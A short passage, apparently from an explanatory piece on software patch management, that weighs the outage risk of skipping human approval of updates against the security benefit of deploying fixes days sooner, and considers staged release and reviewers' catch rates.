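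The acceptable rate of extra outages is much lower for an ordinary update. Attackers use only about one new flaw in 180 within a month, so the average benefit of saving two days is 180 times lower. Dropping approval for every update would be worthwhile only if it caused fewer than one extra outage per 1,800 updates. The costs behind these figures are guesses, and a company whose outages endanger patients should give outages far more weight. But one in ten and one in 1,800 are so far apart that quite different guesses would still favour rushing the few fixes for flaws under attack and taking time over the rest.

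Whether to drop approval depends on how often it prevents an outage, and that figure is missing. If reviewers rarely catch anything, dropping approval does little harm, but if they catch one bad update in every 500 updates, dropping it for everything would be a mistake on these numbers. Staged release would make dropping approval safer. If the first group of machines exposed nine out of ten bad updates, a company could drop approval as long as its reviewers would have caught fewer than one bad update in every 180 updates.
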